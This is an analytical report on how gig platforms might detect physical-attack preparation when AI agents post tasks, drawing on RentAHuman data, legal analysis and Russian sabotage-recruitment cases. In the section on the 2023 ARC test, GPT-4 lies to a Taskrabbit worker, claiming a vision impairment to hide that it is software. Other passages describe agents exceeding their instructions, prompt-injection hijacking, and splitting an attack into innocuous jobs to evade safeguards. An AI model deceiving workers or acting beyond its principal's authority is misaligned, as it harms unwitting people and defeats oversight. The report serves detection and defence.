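# Detecting AI-directed suspicious tasks on gig and freelance platforms

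## Gig platforms and AI agents that hire people

A gig platform is an online service where people or firms pay workers for short tasks, such as assembling a wardrobe, delivering a parcel or labelling a photograph. The requester is the account that posts and pays for a task. Until recently, a person nearly always made the decisions behind that account. Now an AI agent can also make them. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts through software tools with little step-by-step human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

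Someone planning a physical attack needs things bought, collected, delivered or photographed, and could pay several strangers to do one task each without telling them what it is for. A person who carries out a step of a crime without knowing its purpose is an unwitting worker. People used unwitting workers long before AI, but AI agents could take over the recruiting. Semafor noted in February 2026 that AI safety activists have often warned that a system without a body could still act in the physical world by paying people who have one. Detection means noticing such requests in time, from signs in the task, account, payment or delivery, without interfering with ordinary errands.

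### Kinds of platform

Errand platforms such as Taskrabbit send a worker to a place to do a job by hand. The jobs are typically domestic, and Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service* incorporate separate conditions for prepaid IKEA assembly. On delivery platforms, a job consists of a pick-up, a drop-off and a time, and the courier often knows little about the contents. On freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, jobs are longer and more skilled, and most of the work is remote. Microtask platforms divide on-screen work into pieces that take seconds or minutes. Software has been handing out work for years on the best known of these, Amazon Mechanical Turk, whose *Participation Agreement* expressly covers access "by automated means".

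Some marketplaces are designed for AI agents as customers. The prominent example is RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026. On another, *Pay Humans*, an agent posts a job, the service matches it to a human expert, and the expert gets paid once the agent accepts the result. Agents reach these services through an application programming interface (API), which is a published set of commands that one program can send to another, or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets AI agents find and use outside tools. Either way, an agent hires a person through the same sort of operation it uses to look up a weather forecast. A correctly formatted request does not prove that the agent's principal wanted the task done. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, cautions that MCP helps systems work together but does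 not establish trustworthy delegation.

### One errand from posting to payment

Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces the documentation for RentAHuman's MCP server, which includes a sample errand that pays a fixed $35 for going to the post office, showing valid ID and collecting a package.

The agent first needs an account. According to the documentation, it can register itself with a name and an email address, or use a pairing code to link to a human operator. Open Skill Index's *rentahuman*, a listing of the same service for agent developers, describes stricter rules: anyone can browse workers, but posting requires a linked operator. The agent then sends a title, a description, an estimate of the hours, a price and the number of workers wanted, from one to 500.

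Workers can then apply to the posting, and the agent reads the applications and accepts one, or the agent can search the directory by skill and hourly rate, open a conversation and hire somebody directly. For a direct hire, a standard account receives a link to a checkout page run by the payment firm Stripe, and the money goes into escrow, where a third party holds it until the work is done. Larger "enterprise" accounts pay afterwards.

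The worker collects the package and sends proof. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes this as typically a photograph with a time stamp or location data, which the agent can review. If the agent approves, the platform releases the money. On a targeted hire, no response counts as approval, and in the documentation's example the worker is paid two days after the deadline. A dissatisfied requester can open a dispute, which freezes the escrow until an administrator has reviewed the case. The documentation mentions platform staff reviewing a task only in these disputes, which are triggered by bad work, so an errand that served a crime and went smoothly would never reach staff by that route.

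Taskrabbit works much the same way but involves more human contact. The customer describes the job, selects its size, chooses a worker from a list with prices, and settles the details by chat. Afterwards, the worker reports the hours and expenses, and the customer leaves a review and perhaps a tip.

No single party sees the whole errand. The platform sees the most: the text of the posting, messages sent through the site, the applications, the proof, and everything else the same account has posted. It can also tell how a posting arrived. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 RentAHuman postings in February 2026 and found that the server gives web, API and MCP accounts different identifiers, and that about a third of the postings had come through the API or MCP. The platform doesn't see the principal's purpose or any related task the same principal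 has placed elsewhere.

The worker sees a description, a price, a place and a display name. The display name may be little help in telling whether a person or an AI agent is hiring. In RentAHuman's records, the field for the type of requester was set to "human" for 300 of the 303 postings, including all those submitted through the API or MCP.

The payment firm sees a payer, a recipient, an amount and a time, and has no obvious need to see the task description. At task.coop, a very small errand site, Stripe collects and holds the customer's money and the site stores no full card numbers, according to the site's *Terms of Service*. The task description and the full card details are therefore held by different companies. RentAHuman's escrow accepts USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, as well as cards, according to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, so the payment trail there can also take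 a different form.

### The 2023 Taskrabbit test

The idea of an AI system hiring a person became widely known in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, had tested the model for dangerous abilities before release. The team, later renamed METR, published *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) on 17 March. In the episode that drew the most attention, GPT-4 got a Taskrabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from software. The transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows that humans played a much larger part than in the common retelling, in which the model acts alone.

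The researchers told the model in its prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. They gave it a working Taskrabbit login, a false name, a phone number, an email account and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no browser, so a researcher carried out each command by hand and typed back what the screen showed. The team said the researcher was fairly forgiving when a command was ambiguous.

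Within that setup, GPT-4 wrote the task description, offered $20, chose a worker and answered the worker's questions in the chat. The worker opened the account. When GPT-4 tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and planned to pass the problem to a copy of itself. A researcher replaced the model's reasoning with a note that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs, and the model then sent the worker a screenshot. After solving one puzzle, the worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse, and it replied that it had a vision impairment, a lie nobody had scripted. The worker solved the second puzzle too and received five stars and a 10% tip, but by then the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researchers stopped.

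The test is weak evidence of independent action in 2023 but better evidence about workers, since a person on an ordinary errand platform took instructions from a language model, became suspicious, and carried on after one plausible sentence. The help with browsing also matters less now. Zhu and Cai report that in the original study of WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the best GPT-4 agent completed about 14% of tasks against 78% for people, and that later systems built to operate computers made substantial gains. An agent that can use a browser can use Taskrabbit through the ordinary web page, as the fictitious customer did. Mehta and Deshkumar note that their own count of one third is a minimum, because automated browser sessions look like human ones.

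### RentAHuman since February 2026

Software developers Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman on 1 February 2026, after building it in about a day and a half. Becher reports 130 sign-ups by the next morning and more than 145,000 within days. The total reached about 539,000 some two weeks after launch and was above 590,000 by 11 March. In July, JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) put it at more than 776,000. On 3 December, RentAHuman's homepage advertised over 787,000 profiles listing more than 100 countries. Growth has therefore nearly stopped since the summer, though all of these figures are the company's own.

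The site has far more workers than tasks, and the tasks are harder to count. Becher compared the 590,000 workers in March with 11,300 active "bounties", the site's word for posted tasks, and got roughly 50 people per task. That ratio is probably much too low. When Mehta and Deshkumar collected their 303 postings, the homepage listed 12,049 bounties. The 303 postings had exactly 12,049 places for workers in total, since a single request for social media followers can have 500 places. If the March figure also counted places, the number of separate tasks was in the hundreds. Only 168 of the 303 postings were still open, which is more than 3,000 registered workers for each.

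The number of completed tasks matters most for detection, since a profile that nobody hires carries out no tasks, but accounts of this number conflict. Tani told Becher that workers had completed more than 5,500 jobs. Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI tools, summarises a contradictory investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*. According to the post, researcher Christopher Helm found the platform's data unprotected and downloaded it in February. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates, and every profile showed zero bookings.

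That summary is second-hand and comes from a firm with a commercial interest. The two claims may also be less contradictory than they seem, because RentAHuman treats direct bookings and posted bounties as separate functions, and a count of bookings could miss work done through postings. But the public records of postings don't support the larger number either. Requesters had marked 37 of the 303 postings as complete, and 35 of those 37 showed no worker hired. Some people have certainly done paid errands through the site, but the number is unknown, and the December homepage gives no count of tasks posted or finished.

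Reece Rogers of WIRED spent two days in February looking for work on RentAHuman and earned nothing. Ars Technica reprinted his account as *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), and The Decoder summarised it in *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He cut his rate to $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him. He applied to listen to a podcast and post about it for $10, and heard nothing. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic, then sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. For a third job, putting up flyers at 50 cents each, he took a cab to a meeting point that changed on the way, then learned that the flyers were not ready. Every task turned out to be advertising for an AI startup.

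Rogers also found human founders closely steering the supposedly autonomous bots. Futurism's *Liberation Day* describes a similar job from March that was not strictly automated. A content creator released a lobster into the sea and filmed it for a bot called Klawfman, then complained that he had not been paid. The bot's human handlers said that he had. The labels on this marketplace are therefore misleading, since software appears in the records as human and people promoting a product pose as software.

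The company has since moved towards steadier business. The startup investor Y Combinator took it into its spring 2026 programme. Y Combinator's profile of the company, *RentAHuman*, lists a team of three, data collection for AI and robotics firms, and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. The company also sells workers a monthly verification subscription.

### Where a harmful task can come from

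A task is AI-directed if an AI agent decided its content, its timing or which worker to hire, whatever the agent's principal intended. Most such tasks are presumably as ordinary as the post office errand. Zhu and Cai describe a working agent as a system *S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*, *U*), where *M* is the model, *H* the surrounding software that gives it tools, memory and permissions, *E* the environment it acts in, and *U* the user or institution that delegates authority. The harm in a task can originate with the user (*U*), in the model and its software (*M* and *H*), or through the environment (*E*).

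When the principal is malicious, the failure is at *U*. The human supplies the intent, and the agent posts the tasks, selects the workers and pays them. The agent may have no more information about the purpose than the workers do. This is the only source that Mehta and Deshkumar observed directly. They saw people using the API to automate fraud.

An agent can also exceed its instructions by pursuing a legitimate goal through means its principal never approved. Semafor mentions an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. People want this kind of initiative from an agent, but the same freedom could cause trouble if the agent chose its means less wisely. The evidence that agents have overstepped is thin. Mehta and Deshkumar point to an account named "Cursor Agent", apparently a coding assistant, that posted seven software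 and design jobs, perhaps without its developer's knowledge, but they could not rule out that a human was operating the account. An agent choosing a physical attack in this way remains hypothetical.

Hijacking works through *E*. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a worker's message, and the agent follows them. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no instance on RentAHuman, but they argue that any agent with access to the marketplace is exposed if its defences against injection fail. The hijacked agent's account, payment card and posting history would all belong to an innocent person.

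How a platform should respond to a suspicious task depends on the source of the harm. If the agent has overstepped or a stranger has hijacked it, the principal is the best person to ask, and confirming whether they meant to order the task might settle the matter in minutes. If the principal is malicious, the same question would warn them that the platform is suspicious. A platform usually can't tell from a single posting which situation it is in.

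A preliminary search of public sources found no documented physical attack that an AI agent had directed through hired workers, and none of the six kinds of abuse in Mehta and Deshkumar's study is a physical attack. This is somewhat reassuring, since these marketplaces seem to have handled little work, but such a case would be hard to recognise. The worker would know only one step of the plan and the client's display name. Investigators who traced the task to an account would still need the platform's records, and probably the agent's own logs, to show that software had made the decisions.

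## What makes a task suspicious when every step is lawful

Even when a worker knows only one lawful step of a plan, someone has to decide whether the task deserves a closer look. Suspicious tasking is a request, or a set of requests, that gives reasonable grounds to suspect it serves a serious crime, even if each step is lawful. Here, the serious crime is a physical attack or preparation for one.

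The definition covers sets of requests because several errands together can reveal what a single errand does not. Reasonable grounds are facts that a second person could check and would also find worrying, so a reviewer's unease is not enough. Whether a task is suspicious depends on the evidence, not the truth about the requester, so a suspicious task can turn out to be innocent, and a task that serves an attack may give no grounds for suspicion.

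### Prohibited tasks, scams and odd requests

A prohibited task breaks a platform's rules, and many of those rules have nothing to do with crime. Taskrabbit's *What is a Prohibited Task, and why is it important?* lists tasks prohibited on the company's delivery service, including those involving anything over 300 pounds, pets, television mounting and long-distance trips, as well as weapons and drugs. The list defines tasks by item or service. A customer who wants a piano moved has requested a prohibited task, but that is no reason to suspect them of anything. Photographing a doorway is on no such list, yet it could be part of a plan to harm the person who lives there.

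Platforms also have broader rules that depend on purpose. Taskrabbit's *Community Standards Policy* bars tasks that break the law or create an unreasonable risk to others, and Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* bars illegal and harmful activities. Terac's *Opportunity Policy*, from another task platform, forbids tasks that plan or facilitate violence. Rules like these prohibit any task that serves an attack, but the platform has to know the task's purpose to apply them. Terac's automated check reads what participants see, such as the description, instructions, links and screening questions, so it cannot detect a purpose that nobody has written down.

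Some scams target the person who takes the job. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a version in which the requester gets the work done during the application stage and never hires or pays anyone. One of them applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application. Platforms should act on such scams, but the evidence they need is about payment, not the purpose of the work. These scams are harder to classify when the job itself helps defraud someone else, because the worker may then be an unwitting accessory as well as a victim.

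Other tasks are merely odd, and oddness alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing. JURIST mentions one worker who was asked to find a tree that looked thirsty and water it, and another who was asked to hold up a street sign for a photo. It is hard to think of a serious crime that either task would serve. Odd tasks are also common on a marketplace that attracts publicity stunts, and RentAHuman's homepage, *Hire humans for any task*, now offers sign campaigns as a standard product.

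### Why the purpose is missing from the text

Honest requesters leave out the purpose too. A courier needs an address and a time, and few people explain to a stranger why they want a shelf put up. Mehta and Deshkumar give the example of a job to phone a public institution and confirm its opening hours, which reads the same however the requester plans to use the answer.

JURIST describes a hypothetical case in which someone tells an AI agent to find out everything it can about a person's daily routine. The agent splits this into errands for different workers. One confirms when somebody leaves a building in the morning, another photographs an address the same person visits in the afternoon, and a third notes which car is outside another address at night. No worker follows anybody, and only the agent and the person who instructed it have the whole routine.

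Some marketplaces forbid the overall aim. AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn Content & Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits stalking and invasion of privacy, but none of the three errands mentions either. JURIST argues that nobody at the platform would see enough to understand what was going on. That criticism is fair for any platform that checks postings one at a time, but it is too strong if all three errands come from one account, because the platform's records would then show a common requester and perhaps a common target.

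*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies the same idea to an attack. In its example, a user gets past an AI agent's safeguards and has it plan an act of terrorism. The agent divides the preparation into five jobs for hired workers. All five are legal, and a worker who received only one would not know about the plan. The jobs also have less in common on the surface than JURIST's three errands, which all concern the same person.

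Both cases are thought experiments, and the nearest documented example took place entirely on computers. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group divided its attacks on roughly thirty organisations into innocuous pieces and used Anthropic's model Claude to carry them out, succeeding in a small number of cases. Claude did the work despite having safeguards against harmful requests, and a courier given one errand has much less information from which to recognise a harmful plan.

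*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how AI agents should hand out work, makes the general point that harmful intent often emerges only when somebody combines the results of the sub-tasks. On gig platforms, the AI agent combines them, so the company that runs the agent may be better placed to notice a harmful plan than any platform where the agent posts.

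### Innocent agency and the responsibility gap

English criminal law has long dealt with people who use others in this way through the rule of innocent agency. Someone who carries out a criminal act without knowing the facts that make it criminal may not be guilty, and the law treats the person who used them as the perpetrator. Krook illustrates this with the old case of Saunders and Archer. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, but his wife was not guilty. A mistaken belief that no crime is taking place can protect a worker in the same way.

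A court can convict someone of helping with a crime only if they knew its essential facts, but Krook notes that a worker who suspects something and decides not to ask may still be guilty through wilful ignorance. A worker who carries on after reading a warning from the platform could therefore find it harder to plead ignorance.

Innocent agency places the blame on whoever arranged the act. If that was an AI agent, it cannot be convicted, so a conviction requires a human who had the necessary intent. Krook calls harm that nobody is held responsible for a "responsibility gap". He considers five scenarios, including an agent that exceeds its instructions, a user who deliberately orders a crime, and a user whom nobody can identify. For each, he asks whether the user, the AI agent, its developer and the hired worker would be liable. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, for the user who orders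 the crime. Ten depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine are no.

This tally makes the gap look wider than it is, because the AI agent accounts for five of the nine, once in each scenario, and nobody expects a court to convict software. The one clear yes is also the most relevant to a planned attack, where a human usually wants the result. Finding that human is the harder problem. Krook points out that if the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only identifiable person, and the police would have a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible. Tomašev and colleagues call for a permanent record of who delegated what to whom, which would protect unwitting workers as well as help investigators.

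### The Barcelona posting

The definition is hard to apply, as a real posting shows. In February 2026, an AI agent with the display name "Clawdia" used RentAHuman's MCP server to request a delivery in Barcelona. The worker was to hand a cold soft drink to a named man at the door of a club at exactly 19:30 that evening. Two researchers separately coded the postings in Mehta and Deshkumar's study, and both marked this one as security-relevant, under reconnaissance and delivery.

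The task can look suspicious because it asked a stranger to approach a particular man at a set place and minute and give him something to drink. But the recipient was apparently the agent's own principal, since the fuller text, which Krook quotes, begins "My human David needs someone to meet him". A man who orders himself a drink gives no grounds to suspect a serious crime. The grounds for concern would be much stronger if the recipient had no connection to the account and no reason to expect a delivery. Anyone can claim that a recipient is their principal, so the platform might still want to confirm it with the person behind the account.

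The label departed from the definition because both coders applied a similar standard, broader than reasonable suspicion of a serious crime, and not because one coder was careless. Their agreement on security relevance across all 303 postings was high, at 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A screening rule scored against such labels would be marked correct for flagging David's drink.

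### Five premises behind detection

For a platform to detect an attack through its tasks and help to stop it, five things must be true:

1. The attack needs physical help from someone outside the plot.
2. The planner requests that help through a platform.
3. The platform can observe something that bears on the purpose.
4. What it observes differs from ordinary work.
5. Someone who can act learns of it in time.

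The chance that detection succeeds is the product of the chances that each of the five premises holds, given the ones before it. If each chance were 80%, to pick a number for illustration, detection would work for 0.8⁵, or about a third, of attacks. Stopping a third of attacks would still be very valuable, so detection can be worthwhile even if no premise holds every time. But a single premise that rarely holds would keep the success rate low, however often the others hold.

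Many attackers act without outside help. Krook discusses two men who used chatbots before acting. Jaswant Singh Chail went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill the Queen, after a chatbot had encouraged him. Another man asked ChatGPT for information before setting fire to a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. Neither hired anyone for the physical part. Outside help matters more to a planner who lives far from the target, or to an AI agent acting without a human accomplice.

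**Use of a platform.** A planner can find help outside gig and freelance platforms. Mehta and Deshkumar list dark-web forums, encrypted messaging and personal networks as the traditional routes. They argue that these take effort and trust, whereas a public marketplace with an API and escrow makes recruiting easy. This is a good reason to expect some planners to use platforms, but we cannot infer from it how many will.

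A platform can observe timing and account history even when it can't see a task's purpose or any related tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar found one MCP account that had posted 20 jobs under three display names, with a median gap of 28 seconds between posts. This is good evidence that software posted the jobs, but it isn't evidence of harm, and automated posting is not unusual on a marketplace built for AI agents.

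The premise that a suspicious task differs from ordinary work looks like the weakest of the five, at least for single postings. On its homepage, RentAHuman invites customers to send someone to inspect a storefront, collect a package or document an event, and a person preparing an attack might want any of these. Mehta and Deshkumar treat the 14 postings in their sample that required a worker on site as a higher-risk group, but nearly every job on an errand platform requires one. Attacks are also so rare that even a fairly reliable signal would mostly flag lawful tasks.

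**Action in time.** The Barcelona job was for the same evening and should have taken half an hour, so a review that took a day would have been useless. Even when there is time, a flag may not lead to action. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) reports that British Columbia and a local school board sued OpenAI in September 2026 over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. They allege that the company flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and chose not to tell the police. No court has tested the claims. A gig platform could fail in the same way if nobody had decided beforehand which flags to report outside the company.

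### Responses to a flag

A flag is only a decision to look more closely. The platform's next step should depend on the strength of the evidence, the potential harm and the consequences of being wrong.

| Response | Evidence needed | Cost if the task is lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the requester to explain or confirm | One feature that is unusual for this kind of task | A few minutes |
| Warn the worker, who may decline | A known risk in this kind of task, or something the worker has seen | A lost job, an offended customer |
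| Hold the task for human review | A specific concern that a reviewer can check | Delay |
| Refuse the task | Facts that point to a breach of the rules or a serious crime | The errand does not happen |
| Suspend the account | Strong evidence from one task, or a pattern across several | Loss of service, and perhaps of income |
| Report to the police | Suspicion of an offence that threatens life or safety | Police attention to an innocent person |

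Of the ways a platform can respond to a suspicious task, asking the requester a question requires the least evidence. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that an agent given a doubtful instruction ask for clarification or context where necessary, and refuse where appropriate. A platform can do the same, and in the Barcelona case a question would probably have been enough. But a question can also alert a malicious principal, so a routine confirmation sent to many requesters is safer than a pointed enquiry.

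Workers can stop a task themselves. Taskrabbit's *What should I do if I am on a task* requires delivery workers who find a prohibited item to leave it alone, tell the customer why, take a photograph and contact support. Telling the customer is sensible when the item is a piano, but a worker who suspects a crime may not want to explain that to the customer. The same guidance lets anyone who feels unsafe simply stop and contact support.

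For riskier postings, Mehta and Deshkumar propose human approval whenever the number of workers, the price or the category passes a set threshold. The threshold can't be too low, because people who face constant false alarms start approving requests without much thought. Tomašev and colleagues, who warn of this alarm fatigue, would let routine tasks through and require more scrutiny only as the uncertainty or the stakes rise.

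A platform that refuses a task or suspends an account may have to explain why to the requester. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires a clear and specific explanation when a provider restricts content or a profile for being illegal or breaking its terms, according to *Obligations for providers of hosting services* by Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission. *Layer two providers of hosting services*, a guide by the law firm Allen & Overy, adds that the explanation must include the facts, the rule and the user's means of redress. Such an explanation is awkward to give for a set of lawful errands, because no single posting breaks a rule and the platform would have to describe the pattern it found suspicious.

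A platform might have to report a task to the police before it has enough evidence to justify closing the account, because Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires only a suspicion of a sufficiently grave offence. Germany's federal police (BKA) explain in *Notification obligation pursuant to Article 18 of the Digital Services Act* that a hosting provider must promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of an offence threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. Since February 2024, the duty has applied to hosting providers of every size, which would probably include a gig platform that stores postings for users in the EU. The duty begins when the provider becomes aware of the information, so Article 18 does not itself require platforms to search for it. The BKA asks for the relevant facts and time of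 publication, the account details, an internal reference number and, if available, an IP address.

It is unclear how much information amounts to a suspicion. The BKA leaves the initial assessment to the provider, case by case. The European Commission spent seven weeks last winter asking which parts of the process need clarifying and which offences count (*Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions*, 2026). Company figures are not much help yet. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline, so outsiders can't tell whether the total is too high or too low.

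In JURIST's example, any one of the three errands would justify a question at most. A platform that connected all three to the same person would have good reason to hold them for review and refuse further ones. If it also knew that the requester had threatened that person, it should go straight to the police.

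## What paid-per-task sabotage cases reveal about warning signs

The closest real cases involve human recruiters instead of AI agents. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, police across Europe have arrested people who took paid jobs online to photograph railways, post parcels, paint slogans or set fires. Officials and journalists call them "disposable agents", untrained people whom a handler hires remotely, pays by the task and considers expendable. Western governments attribute the campaign to Russian intelligence, which turned to such recruits after European countries expelled hundreds of its officers. Moscow denies the accusations (Sahuquillo, 2026, *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen*).

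### How researchers count the cases

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, and GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava, keep one of the fullest public lists of these incidents. Their first report listed 110 incidents and 131 perpetrators up to July 2025, according to *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025). ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) updated the totals to 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators by February 2026. Poland had the most incidents, with 31, followed by France with 20.

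ICCT adds an incident only when it can confidently attribute it to Moscow, often after an investigation ends. Of the 41 incidents in the update, 29 were older ones that had only now come to light, including 20 from 2024, so counts for any recent year are too low. Counts with looser criteria can be too high. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but The Moscow Times (2026) reports that these include repeated drone sightings near airports and military sites. ICCT has confirmed 15 incidents in Germany over four years.

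*Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, draws on a workshop of police, academics, investigative journalists and policy experts in Warsaw in November 2025, and on interviews with firms that trace cryptocurrency. Participants spoke without attribution, and the paper acknowledges gaps in the financial data. It is a good source on how recruiters work and pay, but it can't show how common each practice is. RUSI also cites a narrower count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, in which incidents of arson and serious sabotage rose from two in 2022 to 12 in 2023 and 34 in 2024.

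### Recruits and their pay

Of the 172 people in ICCT's data, about 95% had no formal link to Russian intelligence and 44 had a criminal record. Eleven were under 18 and another 14 were between 18 and 21, so teenagers recruited through their phones do exist but are not typical. The largest group was people from former Soviet states, mostly in their thirties to fifties and often unemployed or in debt. About half of the perpetrators travelled to the target country for the job and left straight afterwards.

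Money was the main motive. According to RUSI's participants, graffiti might earn a recruit only a few dollars and putting up a camera $400, while offers for murder went as high as $10,000. Some handlers did not pay what they had promised. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius got a used car instead of €10,000. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe*, handlers promised £9,000 to Dylan Earl, who organised a warehouse fire in London, but reportedly cut the sum because he had not waited for their final go-ahead.

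A platform could not identify sabotage tasks by price alone, because a few hundred euros is also a plausible fee for a day's skilled work with travel. Pay that is far too high for the task is a more informative sign. *Russia's eyes and ears and hands*, from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, gives the example of €400 for spray-painting, although RUSI's much lower figure for graffiti suggests that sabotage tasks are not always overpaid.

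### What the recruits knew

Reports about these cases often describe recruits as unaware, which can mean either that they don't know the job is part of a crime, or that they know it is but don't know Russia is paying.

In London, three people in their twenties set fire to a warehouse on the night of 20 March 2024 and filmed it. One of the burned units held humanitarian aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. Sahuquillo reports that British investigators concluded the three did not know they were working for Russia, though they almost certainly knew they were committing arson. ICCT classes the group that Earl led among recruits who acted out of pro-Kremlin conviction, so the accounts don't fully agree on who knew they were working for Russia.

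A trial in Stuttgart comes much closer to the problem on gig platforms. In March 2025, three Ukrainians were involved in sending two parcels of car parts containing active GPS trackers from Cologne to Ukraine. Prosecutors argued that the parcels were meant to map transport routes for later fire attacks. On 18 August 2026, the court convicted one man, Yevhen B., and acquitted the other two. *Die Justiz und die „Wegwerf-Agenten“* (Flade, 2026) explains that the judges did not find it proven that the two knew they were working for a Russian state body or were part of any attack plan. Nobody had paid them, they apparently did not know the people behind the job, and posting a parcel was not in itself a crime.

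Yevhen B. had recruited one of the others, an acquaintance. The court found that he had acted secretively, avoided leaving traces and known what the trackers were for. The presiding judge said he must have known the trackers could help someone spy on targets for sabotage, according to the Associated Press' *Ukrainian convicted of espionage in Germany gets prison* (2026). The court sentenced him to one year and three months.

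At the other extreme, some recruiters openly offer money for serious crimes. *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), by the investigative reporting network OCCRP, describes how journalists posed as a part-time land surveyor in Estonia and answered an advertisement on Telegram in July 2024. The account was called "Privet Bot", but a person seemed to be writing most of the messages. The recruiter asked for proof of identity and military experience, and soon offered money for arson and murder. Officials from four European security agencies said the chat closely resembled real cases they had seen.

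Some recruits did not realise they were helping with a crime. RUSI's participants mentioned Ukrainians who were unaware of the true nature of their tasks, and ICCT describes young people whom recruiters lured under false pretences. ICCT's update does not count such recruits, and their share of the total is unknown.

### How many plots were stopped

Of the 110 incidents in the first ICCT and GLOBSEC report, plotters carried out 89 and authorities foiled 21, or 19%. The researchers warned that the number of foiled plots was probably much higher, since intelligence services do not always disclose them. According to a summary in The Moscow Times, the Financial Times reported that more plots had failed than succeeded. If about 89 attacks were completed, that would mean at least 90 were foiled, more than four times the 21 listed publicly. Both claims can be true if most foiled plots stay secret,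 but outsiders cannot check this.

Arrests stopped most of the foiled plots that are described in any detail. In October 2025, Romanian and Polish authorities jointly broke up a plan to send two incendiary parcels through a courier company. Police arrested the three men in the Stuttgart case before anyone attempted a fire. Other plots failed through incompetence. In September 2024, for example, two men travelled from Spain to Lithuania but failed to set their target alight. The Financial Times also attributed the failures to the use of amateurs.

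Public accounts of these cases rarely explain what first alerted the police. It could have been an informant, an intercepted message, a payment or a worried recruit, and each would suggest a different kind of screening. The cases are therefore much better evidence of what investigators found afterwards than of what would have exposed a plot beforehand.

Telegram is one documented example of a platform taking action. Advertisements for "Privet Bot" appeared at least eight times in about a year on a channel with 550,000 subscribers. After the journalists sent Telegram their findings on 23 September 2024, users in several EU countries partly lost access to the channel. Telegram told the journalists that it normally removes properly reported content within an hour, and that no EU authority had reported these channels through the official route. The advertisements were easy to recognise because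 they openly invited people to join a fight against Ukraine's allies, but nothing happened until someone complained.

### Five signs and their lawful doubles

A sign is useful only if it is more common among harmful tasks than among lawful ones. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio:

P(sign | harmful task) ÷ P(sign | lawful task)

The European cases give some evidence of how often a warning sign appears in sabotage jobs, but none of how often it appears in lawful errands, because the researchers had no reason to collect those. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of sabotage jobs and 75% of lawful errands require a photograph as proof. The requirement would then be only 1.2 times as common in sabotage jobs, which would make it almost worthless as a warning.

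**A progression from small jobs to serious ones** is the best documented of the five warning signs. ICCT found that handlers often began with simple tasks for very little money, then raised the difficulty and the pay, in some cases up to major arson or explosives attacks. Many early tasks involved watching a place. Four people charged in Latvia had allegedly photographed and filmed possible targets for their organisers, and Polish authorities accused five others of photographing critical infrastructure. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian intelligence recruits refugees and migrants in NATO countries for espionage* describes arrests of suspects whose alleged job was to install hidden cameras at railway hubs.

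*Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works* (2026), an opinion piece in The Moscow Times, points out that Soviet services also gave new agents easy assignments and promoted those who did well. *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe* (Schuurman, 2026) supports the comparison with data on 145 agents, more than a third of whom took part in several operations.

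Honest clients also start with small tasks and move on to larger ones. A company that needs a long translation may first pay a freelancer to translate a page. Because growth in size or pay is normal, a better warning sign is a change in the type of task, such as when a requester pays someone to photograph a building and then asks the same person to leave something inside it. Some plots also skip the small early tasks. "Privet Bot" proposed serious crimes in its first conversation.

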